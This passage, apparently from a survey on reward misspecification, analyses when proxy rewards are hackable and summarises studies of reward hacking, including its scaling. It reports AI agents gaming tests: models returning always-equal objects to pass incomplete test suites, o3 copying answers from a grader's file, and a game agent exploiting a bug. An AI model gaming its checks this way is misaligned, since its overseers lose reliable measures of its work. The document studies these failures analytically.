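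They also show that no matching guarantee holds for errors in a transition model. Their example has two states, and the agent starts in each with probability one half. It earns 1 for taking action 0 in state 0 or action 1 in state 1, and nothing otherwise. One policy always takes the rewarded action, so it earns 1 per step whatever the transitions. Another never takes it and earns nothing. A third always takes action 0 and earns an amount in between. Every transition model ranks these three policies in the same order, so any two models that are unexploitable are also equivalent, even though the visit counts do not lie on one line. Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that any simple condition determines when the guarantee holds for finite classes.

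### Counting the ties that a simplification must keep

A simplification has to keep every tie of the true reward, so the rotation can pass only through rewards that do so. Skalse and colleagues give a procedure for deciding whether this leaves enough room to turn:

1. Group the policies by true return.
2. In each group, pick one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of the others.
3. Pool the differences from all the groups and count how many are linearly independent. Call this number $d$.

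Let $D$ be the behavioural dimension of the class. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

$$d \le D - 2.$$

A reward's ranking of policies depends on $D$ numbers, its slopes along $D$ independent directions of behaviour. A proxy that keeps a tie must have zero slope along the difference between the tied policies. Together, the differences from all the ties impose $d$ independent conditions, which leaves $D - d$ numbers free.

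If the ties leave only one number free, every proxy that keeps them is a multiple of the true reward, so it ranks policies the same way, ranks them in reverse, or is trivial, just as when policies vary continuously. If two or more numbers are free, the designer can gradually change the true reward towards its negative without passing through zero, and stop at the first new tie to get a simplification. If no numbers are free, the true reward is itself trivial. A non-trivial reward therefore has no simplification exactly when its ties determine it up to scale.

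Skalse and colleagues give two reasons why $d$ may be large. First, a large group of tied policies may behave in many different ways. A group of ten, for example, can produce up to nine independent differences. Second, there may be many groups of tied policies, and the way members differ may vary from group to group. Ten pairs of tied policies can produce ten independent differences. But if the members of each pair differ only in which side of the table the robot passes on its way to some destination, all ten differences are the same vector and count once.

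### An off-by-one error in the published condition

The condition printed in the paper uses $D + 1$, the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors, instead of $D$. Testing both values on the true reward (0, 3, 2, 1) shows which is right.

- The returns of $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{10}$ and $\pi_{11}$ are 1, 1, 5 and 3, so the only tie is between $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$, and $d = 1$.
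- The four visit-count vectors include three independent ones. The printed condition is then 1 ≤ 3 − 2, which holds, so it predicts a non-trivial simplification.
- The differences include only two independent ones. The condition is then 1 ≤ 2 − 2, which fails, so it rules a simplification out.

In the plot, $\pi_{01}$ is directly above $\pi_{00}$, so a proxy that keeps the tie must have zero vertical slope. Its return then depends only on the horizontal coordinate, so the proxy is equivalent to the true reward, reverses it, or is trivial. Skalse and colleagues' computer search supports this conclusion, since they found that no ranking in this environment allows more than one tie without becoming trivial.

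The error comes from constant rewards. The proof treats a reward as trivial only if its vector is zero once everything that cannot affect returns has been removed. But a reward of 1 for every action, which gives each policy a return of 2 here, has a nonzero vector and still ranks no policy above another. It takes up one of the dimensions that the proof counts as free. The theorem about unhackable proxies has a gap for the same reason, and the 2026 paper corrects only that theorem.

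A corollary needs the same repair. It states that a non-trivial simplification always exists if a class has at least two policies and no two of them tie. This fails with exactly two policies, because the only possible tie is the trivial one. With no ties, $d = 0$, so the corrected condition requires $D \ge 2$, which again means that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. These repairs leave the main idea of the theorem intact, but they matter for small examples, where people are most likely to work out the condition by hand.

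### More policies and more dimensions

Skalse and colleagues write that a less diverse class has "more potential for simplification", because its ranking puts fewer constraints on the reward. This does not always hold if diversity means $D$, since a smaller $D$ makes the condition harder to meet for a given $d$.

Removing policies can make a simplification possible or rule it out. With the true reward (0, 3, 2, 1), the set of all four deterministic policies allows no simplification. Removing $\pi_{01}$ eliminates the tie and leaves $D$ at 2, so the designer can tie $\pi_{11}$ with $\pi_{10}$ and keep $\pi_{00}$ below them. Removing $\pi_{00}$ as well leaves only two policies, so $D$ falls to 1 and the simplification is no longer possible.

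The condition is easiest to meet when $n$ policies have the maximum of $n-1$ independent differences, as in an environment with one state and $n$ actions. As Padrol and Philippe note, a linear function can then put the points in any order. If the policies have $m$ different true returns, $d$ is $n - m$ and the condition becomes $m \ge 3$, so a designer can simplify any reward that gives the policies at least three different returns. Far less simplification is possible in a class with many more policies than dimensions, because a tie between two policies can force other policies to tie.

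Adding policies to a class can make an unhackable proxy hackable, but never the reverse. If the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, that pair remains in the class when others are added.

### Exchange rates between rooms

The cleaning robot from the first section can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. We can write each combination as a vector of zeros and ones, so that (1, 0, 1) means the attic and the kitchen. The robot's return is the dot product of this vector with the values of the rooms. The theorems on finite classes require only that the return be a weighted sum, so these vectors can replace visit counts as long as every proxy is also a sum over rooms. The eight combinations have behavioural dimension 3. Because cleaning nothing is the zero vector, counting vectors gives the same number as counting differences, so the off-by-one error does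 not appear in this example.

If the rooms are worth (1, 2, 4), the eight combinations have returns from 0 to 7 with no ties, so $d = 0$ and a simplification exists. One example is (1, 1, 2). In order of increasing true return, the combinations have proxy returns 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. This sequence never falls, so the proxy makes some neighbouring combinations tie but never reverses their order.

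Now suppose that (1, 1, 2) is the true reward. The attic ties with the bedroom, and the kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together. The attic and kitchen also tie with the bedroom and kitchen, but this is the same swap of attic for bedroom, so $d = 2$ and the condition fails. A proxy that keeps these ties must give the attic and the bedroom the same value and the kitchen the sum of the two, so it must be a multiple of (1, 1, 2).

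| True reward | Tied pairs | Independent differences $d$ | Examples of simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 4) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) |
| (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 2) | 4 | 1 | (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 2) | 3 | 2 | none |
| (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 2 | none |

The number of tied pairs is a poor guide to how much the ties restrict a proxy. The reward (0, 1, 2) has four tied pairs, more than (1, 1, 2). But the policies in each of the four pairs differ only in whether they clean the attic, which has no value, so together the ties impose only one condition on the proxy.

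The three proxies in the first row are the edges of a cone. Writing the values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen as $a$, $b$ and $k$, a reward ranks the combinations as (1, 2, 4) does whenever $0 < a < b$ and $a + b < k$. Turning one of these inequalities into an equality gives a face of the cone, and turning two of them gives an edge. The reward (0, 0, 1) is a large change from (1, 2, 4), since it makes the attic and the bedroom worthless. It is still a safe proxy for an owner with values (1, 2, 4), because the kitchen is worth more to that owner than the other two rooms together. But it is not very useful, because a robot that maximises it has no reason to clean the attic or the bedroom.

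### Keeping ties and breaking them

The reward (1, 1, 1) has no simplification, but (1, 1, 0) is still an unhackable proxy for it, as described in the first section. The proxy breaks some ties, such as the one between the attic and the kitchen, and creates new ones, since cleaning the kitchen no longer adds any reward. But it reverses no strict preference. The owner strictly prefers one combination to another only when it has more rooms, and ignoring the kitchen removes at most one room from the larger combination, so the proxy never gives the larger combination a lower reward than the smaller one.

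If an owner values three rooms equally, a proxy is unhackable exactly when it never gives one room more value than the other two combined. So (1, 1, 0) passes this test and (1, 0, 0) fails. Hackability is symmetric, so the test also covers the rounding examples from the first section, in which the proxy was (1, 1, 1). True values of 1, 1.5 and 2 pass because 2 is less than 1 + 1.5, and true values of 1, 1.5 and 3 fail because 3 is more.

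More rooms leave less room for error. With an odd number $N$ of rooms, each worth 1 to the owner, the tightest comparison is between the $(N-1)/2$ rooms that the proxy values most and the other $(N+1)/2$ rooms. If each proxy value may be wrong by up to $e$ in either direction, the proxy is certain to be unhackable only if

$$\frac{N-1}{2}(1+e) \le \frac{N+1}{2}(1-e),$$

which simplifies to $e \le 1/N$. With three rooms, each value may be off by a third. With 101 rooms, the margin is about 1%.

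Ties in the true reward therefore restrict simplifications, which must keep them, but give unhackable proxies more freedom, because a pair of policies that the owner values equally cannot be reversed. In the cleaning robot example, the proxies with non-negative room values that add up to 1 form a triangle. An eighth of this triangle is unhackable when the true reward is (1, 2, 4), a sixth when it is (1, 2, 3), and a third when it is (1, 1, 2), which has no simplification. This extra freedom disappears if the robot can vary its probabilities continuously, because breaking a tie then always reverses the order of some other pair.

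Breaking ties also causes trouble when designers work in several steps. The proxies (1, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 1) are both unhackable with respect to (1, 1, 1), but they are hackable with respect to each other, because the first ranks the attic above the kitchen and the second does the opposite. So if one team checks its proxy against the true reward and another checks a second proxy against the first, the second proxy may still reverse the owner's preferences. Simplifications do not have this problem. Skalse and colleagues show that a simplification of a simplification is still a simplification of the original reward, and that two simplifications of the same reward never reverse each other.

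### Features without value

Reward-irrelevant variation includes both details that nobody cares about and valued things that balance. The condition $d \le D - 2$ treats them differently.

Suppose the cleaning robot also chooses which side of the table to pass, in combination with any set of rooms. The class now has 16 policies and one more behavioural dimension. Switching sides never changes the true return, so it also adds one independent difference between tied policies. The condition still holds for the true reward (1, 2, 4), where it changes from 0 ≤ 1 to 1 ≤ 2, and still fails for (1, 1, 2), where it changes from 2 ≤ 1 to 3 ≤ 2. In general, $k$ such independent valueless features add $k$ to both $d$ and $D$, so they don't affect whether a simplification exists.

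Balanced trade-offs increase $d$ without increasing $D$. Going from (1, 2, 4) to (1, 2, 3) and then to (1, 1, 2) leaves the robot's options unchanged but raises $d$ from 0 to 1 to 2. The restriction on the designer comes from the owner's exact indifference between different bundles of things that matter, such as a kitchen versus an attic plus a bedroom. A simplification has to keep each of these trade-offs exactly balanced, and if there are enough of them, no simplification is possible.

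A simplification must give every valueless feature a value of exactly zero. An unhackable proxy on a finite class of policies can give them small nonzero values, but these errors add up. Suppose the true reward is (1, 2, 4), so that unequal returns differ by at least 1, and the proxy adds 0.01 for each valueless detail that the robot can set freely. With 50 details, the bonuses total at most 0.5 and cannot reverse a preference. With 150, they can total 1.5, and the proxy then ranks cleaning nothing with every detail in place above cleaning only the attic with none.

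### Infinite classes without open sets

Some policy classes are infinite but contain no open set, for example when the agent has only one adjustable parameter in an environment with many behavioural dimensions. Neither the theorem about continuous variation nor the results for finite classes apply to them. Skalse and colleagues show with two examples that either outcome is possible. In both, the true reward ranks three policies A, B and C from best to worst, and the proxy ties B with C. The paper prints the same formula for both classes, but its description of the second works only if that class includes mixtures of A and C.

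Both cases can occur in the two-state environment. Let the true reward be (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), and let A, B and C be $\pi_{10}$, $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{00}$.

The first class contains $\pi_{10}$ and every policy that always takes action 0 in state 0 and takes action 1 in state 1 with some probability. The latter policies fill the vertical line from $\pi_{00}$ to $\pi_{01}$. Their true returns range from 1 to 2, but their proxy returns are all 1. Both rewards give $\pi_{10}$ a return of 5. The proxy ranks all the policies on the line equally and reverses no rankings, so it is a non-trivial simplification even though the class is infinite.

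The second class consists of $\pi_{01}$ and every policy that always takes action 0 in state 1 and takes action 1 in state 0 with any probability. The policies other than $\pi_{01}$ fill the horizontal line from $\pi_{00}$ to $\pi_{10}$, and each has the same return under both rewards, between 1 and 5. The reversals from the earlier sections are all in this class. Every policy on the line with a return strictly between 1 and 2 has a higher return than $\pi_{01}$ under the proxy and a lower return than $\pi_{01}$ under the true reward.

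The first class is safe because the proxy gives every policy on its line the same return, and the only other policy, $\pi_{10}$, still has a higher return than all of them. In the second class, the proxy lowers the return of $\pi_{01}$ from 2 to 1 but leaves the returns on the line unchanged, so it ranks some worse policies above $\pi_{01}$. Without the policies on that line with returns above 1 and up to 2, the same proxy would be a simplification again. Skalse and colleagues have no general test for such classes and describe their account of infinite policy sets as incomplete.

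## How the harm from a wrong reward grows with what the agent can do

A hackable proxy can be nearly harmless or disastrous, because the definition of hackability doesn't measure how much harm a reversal does. That harm depends on how much undeserved reward the agent can collect and what it has to give up to collect it.

### Small errors that add up

The cleaning robot's owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the robot can also turn $k$ books on the shelves to face either way, which makes no difference to the owner. The proxy values the rooms correctly but adds 0.05 for each turned book.

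These errors add up like the 0.01 bonuses in the previous section. If the robot never randomises, the proxy is unhackable with up to 20 books. It becomes hackable at 21, because the bonuses then total more than 1, the smallest gap between unequal true returns. If the robot can randomise, one book makes the proxy hackable, because the robot can turn the book while skipping the attic rarely enough that its proxy return still rises.

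However, each of these reversals lowers the true return by less than $0.05k$, because a policy change that lowers the true return raises the proxy return only if the extra bonuses outweigh the loss. With one book, the owner risks losing less than 0.05 from a return of 7. It takes 140 books to put nearly all of that return at risk.

A robot that fully maximises this proxy does no harm, however many books there are. It cleans every room and turns every book, because each of these raises the proxy return and none prevents the others. The errors in the proxy cause harm at the maximum only if turning books uses up something that cleaning rooms also requires.

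### When the errors compete for time

Suppose the robot has three hours and each room takes one hour, so it can clean the whole house only if it leaves the books alone. Both rewards stay the same. The table gives the largest loss at the proxy's best policy for each speed at which the robot can turn books.

| Time per book | Proxy reward per hour of turning books | Rooms skipped | True loss | Books needed for this loss |
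|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.75 | none | 0 | – |
| 2 minutes | 1.5 | attic | 1 | 21 |
| 1 minute | 3 | attic, bedroom | 3 | 101 |
| 30 seconds | 6 | all three | 7 | 321 |

In the third row, skipping the attic frees an hour, enough to turn 60 books. Skipping the bedroom as well increases the reward only if more than 40 books are still left, because 40 bonuses are worth 2, the same as the bedroom, so there must be at least 101 books in total. Skipping the kitchen never increases the reward, because the kitchen earns 4 and another hour of turning books earns 3.

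The reward is equally wrong in every row, and only the robot's speed at a worthless task changes. But a robot that gets faster at everything may do less harm. With 150 books at one minute each, the robot in the third row skips two rooms and the owner loses 3. If it were twice as fast at both cleaning and turning books, it would finish the rooms in 90 minutes and the books in 75, and the owner would lose nothing.

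The table assumes that the robot always finds the policy with the highest proxy return. A robot that searches badly might never try skipping the attic. "More capable" can therefore mean that an agent has more policies available, or that it is better at finding the ones with a high proxy return. Experiments often change both at once.

### Omitted attributes and limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this kind of competition in general. They describe a state of the world $s$ by $L$ attributes, such as a website's ad revenue and the well-being of its users. Human utility $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, limits how high the attributes can be together. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The proxy depends on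 only some of the attributes and is strictly increasing in those, and the agent keeps increasing the proxy towards its maximum.

If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the agent could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which utility eventually falls below any level $u$ chosen in advance. First, for every utility level, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be compact. Here, this means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit unless the state becomes infeasible or utility falls below that level. Second, some omitted attribute must have a low enough lower bound, and how low depends on $u$.

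The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among feasible states with utility of at least $u$, which exists by compactness. From there, the agent can lower the omitted attribute and raise one in the proxy, reaching a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least $u$ has. An agent that gets close enough to the proxy's maximum therefore ends up with utility below $u$.

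Suppose there are two attributes with $x + y \le 0$, utility is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, and the proxy rewards only $x$. At the balanced state (0, 0), utility is −2. The agent lowers $y$ to its minimum and raises $x$ by the same amount. If $y$ cannot go below −3, utility ends at about −20, and if it can go down to −6, utility ends at about −403. If utility were $x + y$ instead, the gain in $x$ would offset the loss in $y$, and utility would stay at 0. With the exponential utility, the loss grows because each further unit moved from $y$ to $x$ lowers utility by more than the one before.

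The lower bound depends on what the agent can do. If a cleaning robot can do no worse than leave rooms dirty, the harm to its owner is at most 7. If it could also flood the kitchen, the bound would be lower, and the same omission from the proxy would cause more harm.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the proxy adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality, and the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), where utility is 18. If the system changes the attributes in each pair equally, utility can first rise to 20, but it then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. This illustrates why a proxy can look good early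 on, but the loss here is limited. Negative attributes also add to the sum of squares, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

The theorem describes what happens eventually but not how quickly. It also assumes that the agent can reach really bad states and can always convert an omitted attribute into one that the proxy includes. Because utility rises with every attribute, the model has no valueless features like the books, so all of the harm comes from differences that the proxy ignores and the human cares about. The published NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mentions doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and notes that the conditions are not very transparent.

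Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, the designer can choose a proxy for which every gain is a gain in true utility. The agent then needs some way to protect attributes that nobody has listed for it. Alternatively, the designer can replace the proxy at short intervals with one based on the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees local improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer replaces the proxy.

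### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to avoid disaster. In their model, an outcome is a full record of what happens, such as every prompt and log that a coding agent will ever receive. The true reward $r^*$ scores each outcome between −1 and 1, regardless of how the agent brought it about. The agent knows exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and it follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

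The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ measures the designer's effort as the number of bits that the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. A fixed-length message conveying the designer's preferences needs at least that many bits, whether it is program code, a written constitution or a set of human choices between pairs of answers.

The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines:

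- The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with random network weights falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly harmless.
- The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a proxy chosen without any such knowledge. An extremely capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

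Let $\bar\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case. The paper calls performance catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, chosen between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. Catastrophe in this sense means doing worse than an agent that knows nothing, by a margin that depends on the threshold. How bad that is in ordinary terms depends on the setting.

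The bound also uses the attainability of an outcome. This is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let $p$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Any proxy that keeps performance at or above the threshold satisfies

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right], \qquad a = V^\dagger,\quad b = \bar V + \bar\sigma/2.$$

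A simple case shows where the two factors come from. All outcomes are sorted at random into 100 groups, and the environment allows only the outcomes in one group, which the designer cannot know in advance. The agent picks the allowed outcome with the highest proxy reward. To get good results on average, the designer needs a proxy that ranks a good outcome highest in many of the groups. If rewards in different groups are unrelated, the designer has to supply information about each group separately. The factor $1/p$ is the number of groups, and the bracket is the average number of bits per group.

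With a threshold of 0.5 and $b = 0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. At one in a billion, the minimum is half a gigabyte. Neither amount is prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get much larger amounts by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer has to list millions or billions of outcomes.

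But the bound counts the bits needed to single out some good outcome, which depends on how rare good outcomes are. Writing that outcome out in full can take far more bits. For the bracket to reach a terabyte, $b$ would have to be smaller than 1 divided by 2 to the power of several trillion. That is conceivable for raw computer logs, since almost every random string of bits is gibberish. However, a designer could teach an agent to avoid gibberish with few examples, and the theorem rules this out by assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent.

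The authors acknowledge that this independence is the least realistic of the theorem's conditions. The theorem also requires that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable, that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and that $\bar V$ is not negative. A second theorem allows some generalisation by grouping outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The same bound then holds, with the attainability of cells in place of that of outcomes.

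Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps the designer, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In their extreme case, an environment allows either every outcome in a cell or none. This assumption seems too pessimistic for large cells. An agent that manages an electricity grid could probably find some way to keep the grid running much as before in most environments. If all the outcomes where it does so form one cell, $p$ is close to 1 and the bound drops to a few bits. A safe proxy might still need far more information, but the theorem would no longer prove that it does.

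Adding policies to the policy class can only lower the bound, because it can make outcomes more attainable. If the agent could bring about any outcome, the designer would only have to describe one good outcome. By contrast, adding policies can only make it harder for a proxy to be unhackable. The results differ because an unhackable proxy must never reverse the true reward's ranking of two policies, while Marklund and colleagues only require the agent's final choice to be good. The danger in their model comes from thoroughly optimising a proxy based on poor information.

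### Why a limited agent can beat the baseline

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises less thoroughly can beat the baseline $V_0$. The agent chooses at random among the policies that tie for best when nobody knows anything about the environment or the true reward. It picks each policy with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda f}$, where $f$ is the policy's expected proxy reward. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent only matches the baseline, and a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. For any budget of bits of information in the proxy, however small, some proxy within the budget and some positive $\lambda$ give an expected true reward above $V_0$.

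The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number $\lambda$, plus independent noise. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, expected true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to the average variance of the true return among the tied policies. The result therefore requires this variance to be positive, which means that some policies that tie for someone who knows nothing must turn out better than others in the actual environment. The theorem also assumes finitely many policies and outcomes.

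The result, which the authors call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable $\lambda$ exist. It does not give the size of the gain or the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm, so it does not tell a designer how to find the right amount. Noise independent of the true reward is also a favourable kind of error. A proxy that systematically overrates bad outcomes could make things worse from the first step of optimisation.

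### Nine wrong rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment on how capability affects the harm. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks: driving autonomous cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related one, and some measured a goal in only part of the environment.

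The main test varied the size of the agent's neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. For five of the nine proxies, the true return fell as the networks grew, and for four of those it fell abruptly. In one traffic task, the proxy rewarded average speed instead of short commutes, as in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. Agents with small networks let their cars merge onto the motorway, and only those with larger networks blocked the ramp.

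The decline in the insulin task was gradual. The proxy measured only health risk, while the patient wanted low expected costs. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the safer treatment cost the patient more overall.

Greater skill helped when it served both the proxy and the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks usually steered better, so the plane survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or moving.

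Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the effective search space of policies, which depends on model size, training steps, actions and observations. That definition mixes the number of available policies with how well the agent searches them. Their four tests differ in which of the two they change:

| What varied | Change in available policies | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
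| Network size, all tasks | more, and training may also find better ones | generally rose | fell for five of nine proxies |
| Training steps, Riverraid | none | rose | rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions, traffic | more | about level | fell |
| Amount of COVID testing | more, since decisions can depend on better data | about level | fell slightly |

Training time gives the clearest test of stronger optimisation, because the network and its actions stay the same. The proxy in that test gave too little weight to smooth movement. A Riverraid proxy with the same kind of error caused no fall in true return in the comparison of network sizes. A proxy can therefore lower true return as one kind of capability increases but not as another does.

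The traffic test comes closest to isolating the effect of a wider policy class. Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed and rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. Halving the step size keeps every acceleration that was already available and adds new ones in between. As the steps got finer, the proxy return stayed roughly constant while the true return fell.

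If stronger optimisation of the proxy had caused the fall, the proxy return should have risen. More likely, finer control gave the agent new ways to earn about the same proxy return, and training settled on some that were worse for commuters. However, this is only one task, and a finer set of actions also changes what the network has to learn.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad. In most cases, the proxy and true returns remained positively correlated even for fully trained agents, although less strongly than early in training. Of the four environments they tested for this, only the traffic task that replaced commute time with speed had a negative correlation.

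### Language models of different sizes

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, expect the problem to get worse as models improve. They argue that a reward score compresses many human aims into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score, and that stronger optimisation pushes models towards whichever is easier to produce. Experiments from 2026 support this in some settings and contradict it in others.

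Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found what they call a scale threshold. They trained Qwen2.5 models to solve programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy. The tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that compares as equal to everything. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests and below 0.1 on the complete set. With the same proxy and training budget, the final hack rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

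The increase is large, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise, especially with none between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. All three models write programs in the same language and could output the same text, so the increase does not come from a larger set of actions. Larger models are probably more likely to come up with a loophole during training, which the reward can then reinforce. When Beigi and colleagues asked the trained models about fixed solutions that exploited a loophole, the smallest seldom recognised that the solution was wrong, that the tests would accept it, and why, while the larger ones usually did.

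A model can recognise a loophole without using it. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did best on these questions, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than that of the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found no such threshold. They trained language models on an observed reward in simple grid-based games with a fixed set of moves, and also computed a hidden reward that reflects the intended goal. Training widened the gap between the two rewards for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The studies may differ because the exploits in these games are easier to find. Taking a forbidden shortcut across a small grid requires much less insight than writing an object that fools a test.

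They also tested larger models without further training, and one result counts against the idea that capability does harm. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini went back and forth between two squares, with an average observed reward of 9.4 and a hidden reward of 12.7. A reasoning version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters completed laps and got an observed reward of 24.1 and a hidden reward of 48.4. GPT-5-mini's loop earned less than completing laps even by the observed reward, so it was a failure to optimise the proxy, although it looks like reward hacking. Better optimisation would have helped under both rewards.

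Two other studies found that stronger models hack less. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the gap that measures reward hacking was smaller for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with up to 32 billion parameters and found less hacking at larger sizes, though the rate was still 11.9% in the best case. Hacking fell most when a larger model was combined with a better reward. Under the poorer of two reward designs, the reward signal pointed the wrong way on average at every size.

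A stronger model can find more loopholes, but it also needs them less because it can solve more tasks as intended. The robot that was faster at everything showed the same effect. This may explain why size helps in some of these experiments and hurts in others. It also means that a trend in model size does not by itself show the effect of widening the policy class.

### Changing the training or the tools separately

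Some of these studies hold the available actions fixed and change only the optimisation. In Beigi and colleagues' main training run, the set of outputs that the 14-billion-parameter model could produce stayed the same. The share of its solutions that passed the proxy tests rose to 86%, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two finished models given the same tools and tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their architecture and initial training, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. This suggests that optimisation caused the difference, although the models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning.

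Thaman also ran the opposite test, giving the same models fewer opportunities for exploits. In one task, an agent has to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file with the answers that the grading program uses and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, such restrictions cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

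This is the clearest evidence that the available policies matter, since the models stayed the same. But Thaman removed actions known to be exploits. Removing the same number of harmless actions would presumably have had little effect, so the experiment does not show that variety in itself causes harm. The benchmark also counts forbidden shortcuts as exploits even when the final answer is right, so a lower exploit rate does not always mean a better result for the user.

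Closing only some of the loopholes can have much less effect. Beigi and colleagues took a partly trained model already hacking in about 40% of its solutions, patched two of the three loopholes and continued training. Within 60 steps, the model was exploiting the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of its solutions, depending on which one they left open. With all three open, the rate levelled off at about 65%. The patches changed the proxy and not the model's possible outputs, but the result shows that one open loophole can replace several closed ones if optimisation continues.

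Reward hacking can also get worse as tasks get larger. In *SpecBench*, the 90th percentile of the hacking gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program to be written, though the fit is loose ($R^2$ = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. *SpecBench* attributes the trend mainly to the fact that parts of a larger program can interact in more ways. If that is right, the gap grows because larger tasks allow a wider range of behaviour.

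But longer programs are also harder to write, and difficulty alone may encourage hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests five models on text-based games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary either the number of loopholes or the difficulty of the honest solution while holding the other constant.

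## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

The earlier sections took the proxy reward as given, but designers often learn it from data, such as an expert's demonstrations or people's choices between two recorded behaviours. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert is pursuing some reward and tries to recover it from the demonstrations. The recovered reward can be more useful than a copy of the expert's policy, because an agent can optimise the reward again when the environment changes.

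Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Russell pointed out the problem in 1998, and in 2000 Ng and Russell described the set of rewards that fit a given optimal policy, which generally contains many rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions the extreme case of a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal.

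Partial identifiability means that several rewards fit even unlimited data equally well, so more data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity. It may still be harmless if those rewards all lead the agent to do the same thing.

### Changes that no behaviour can show

Potential shaping, the addition of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward that came up earlier, goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. Along any path, the discounted additions sum to

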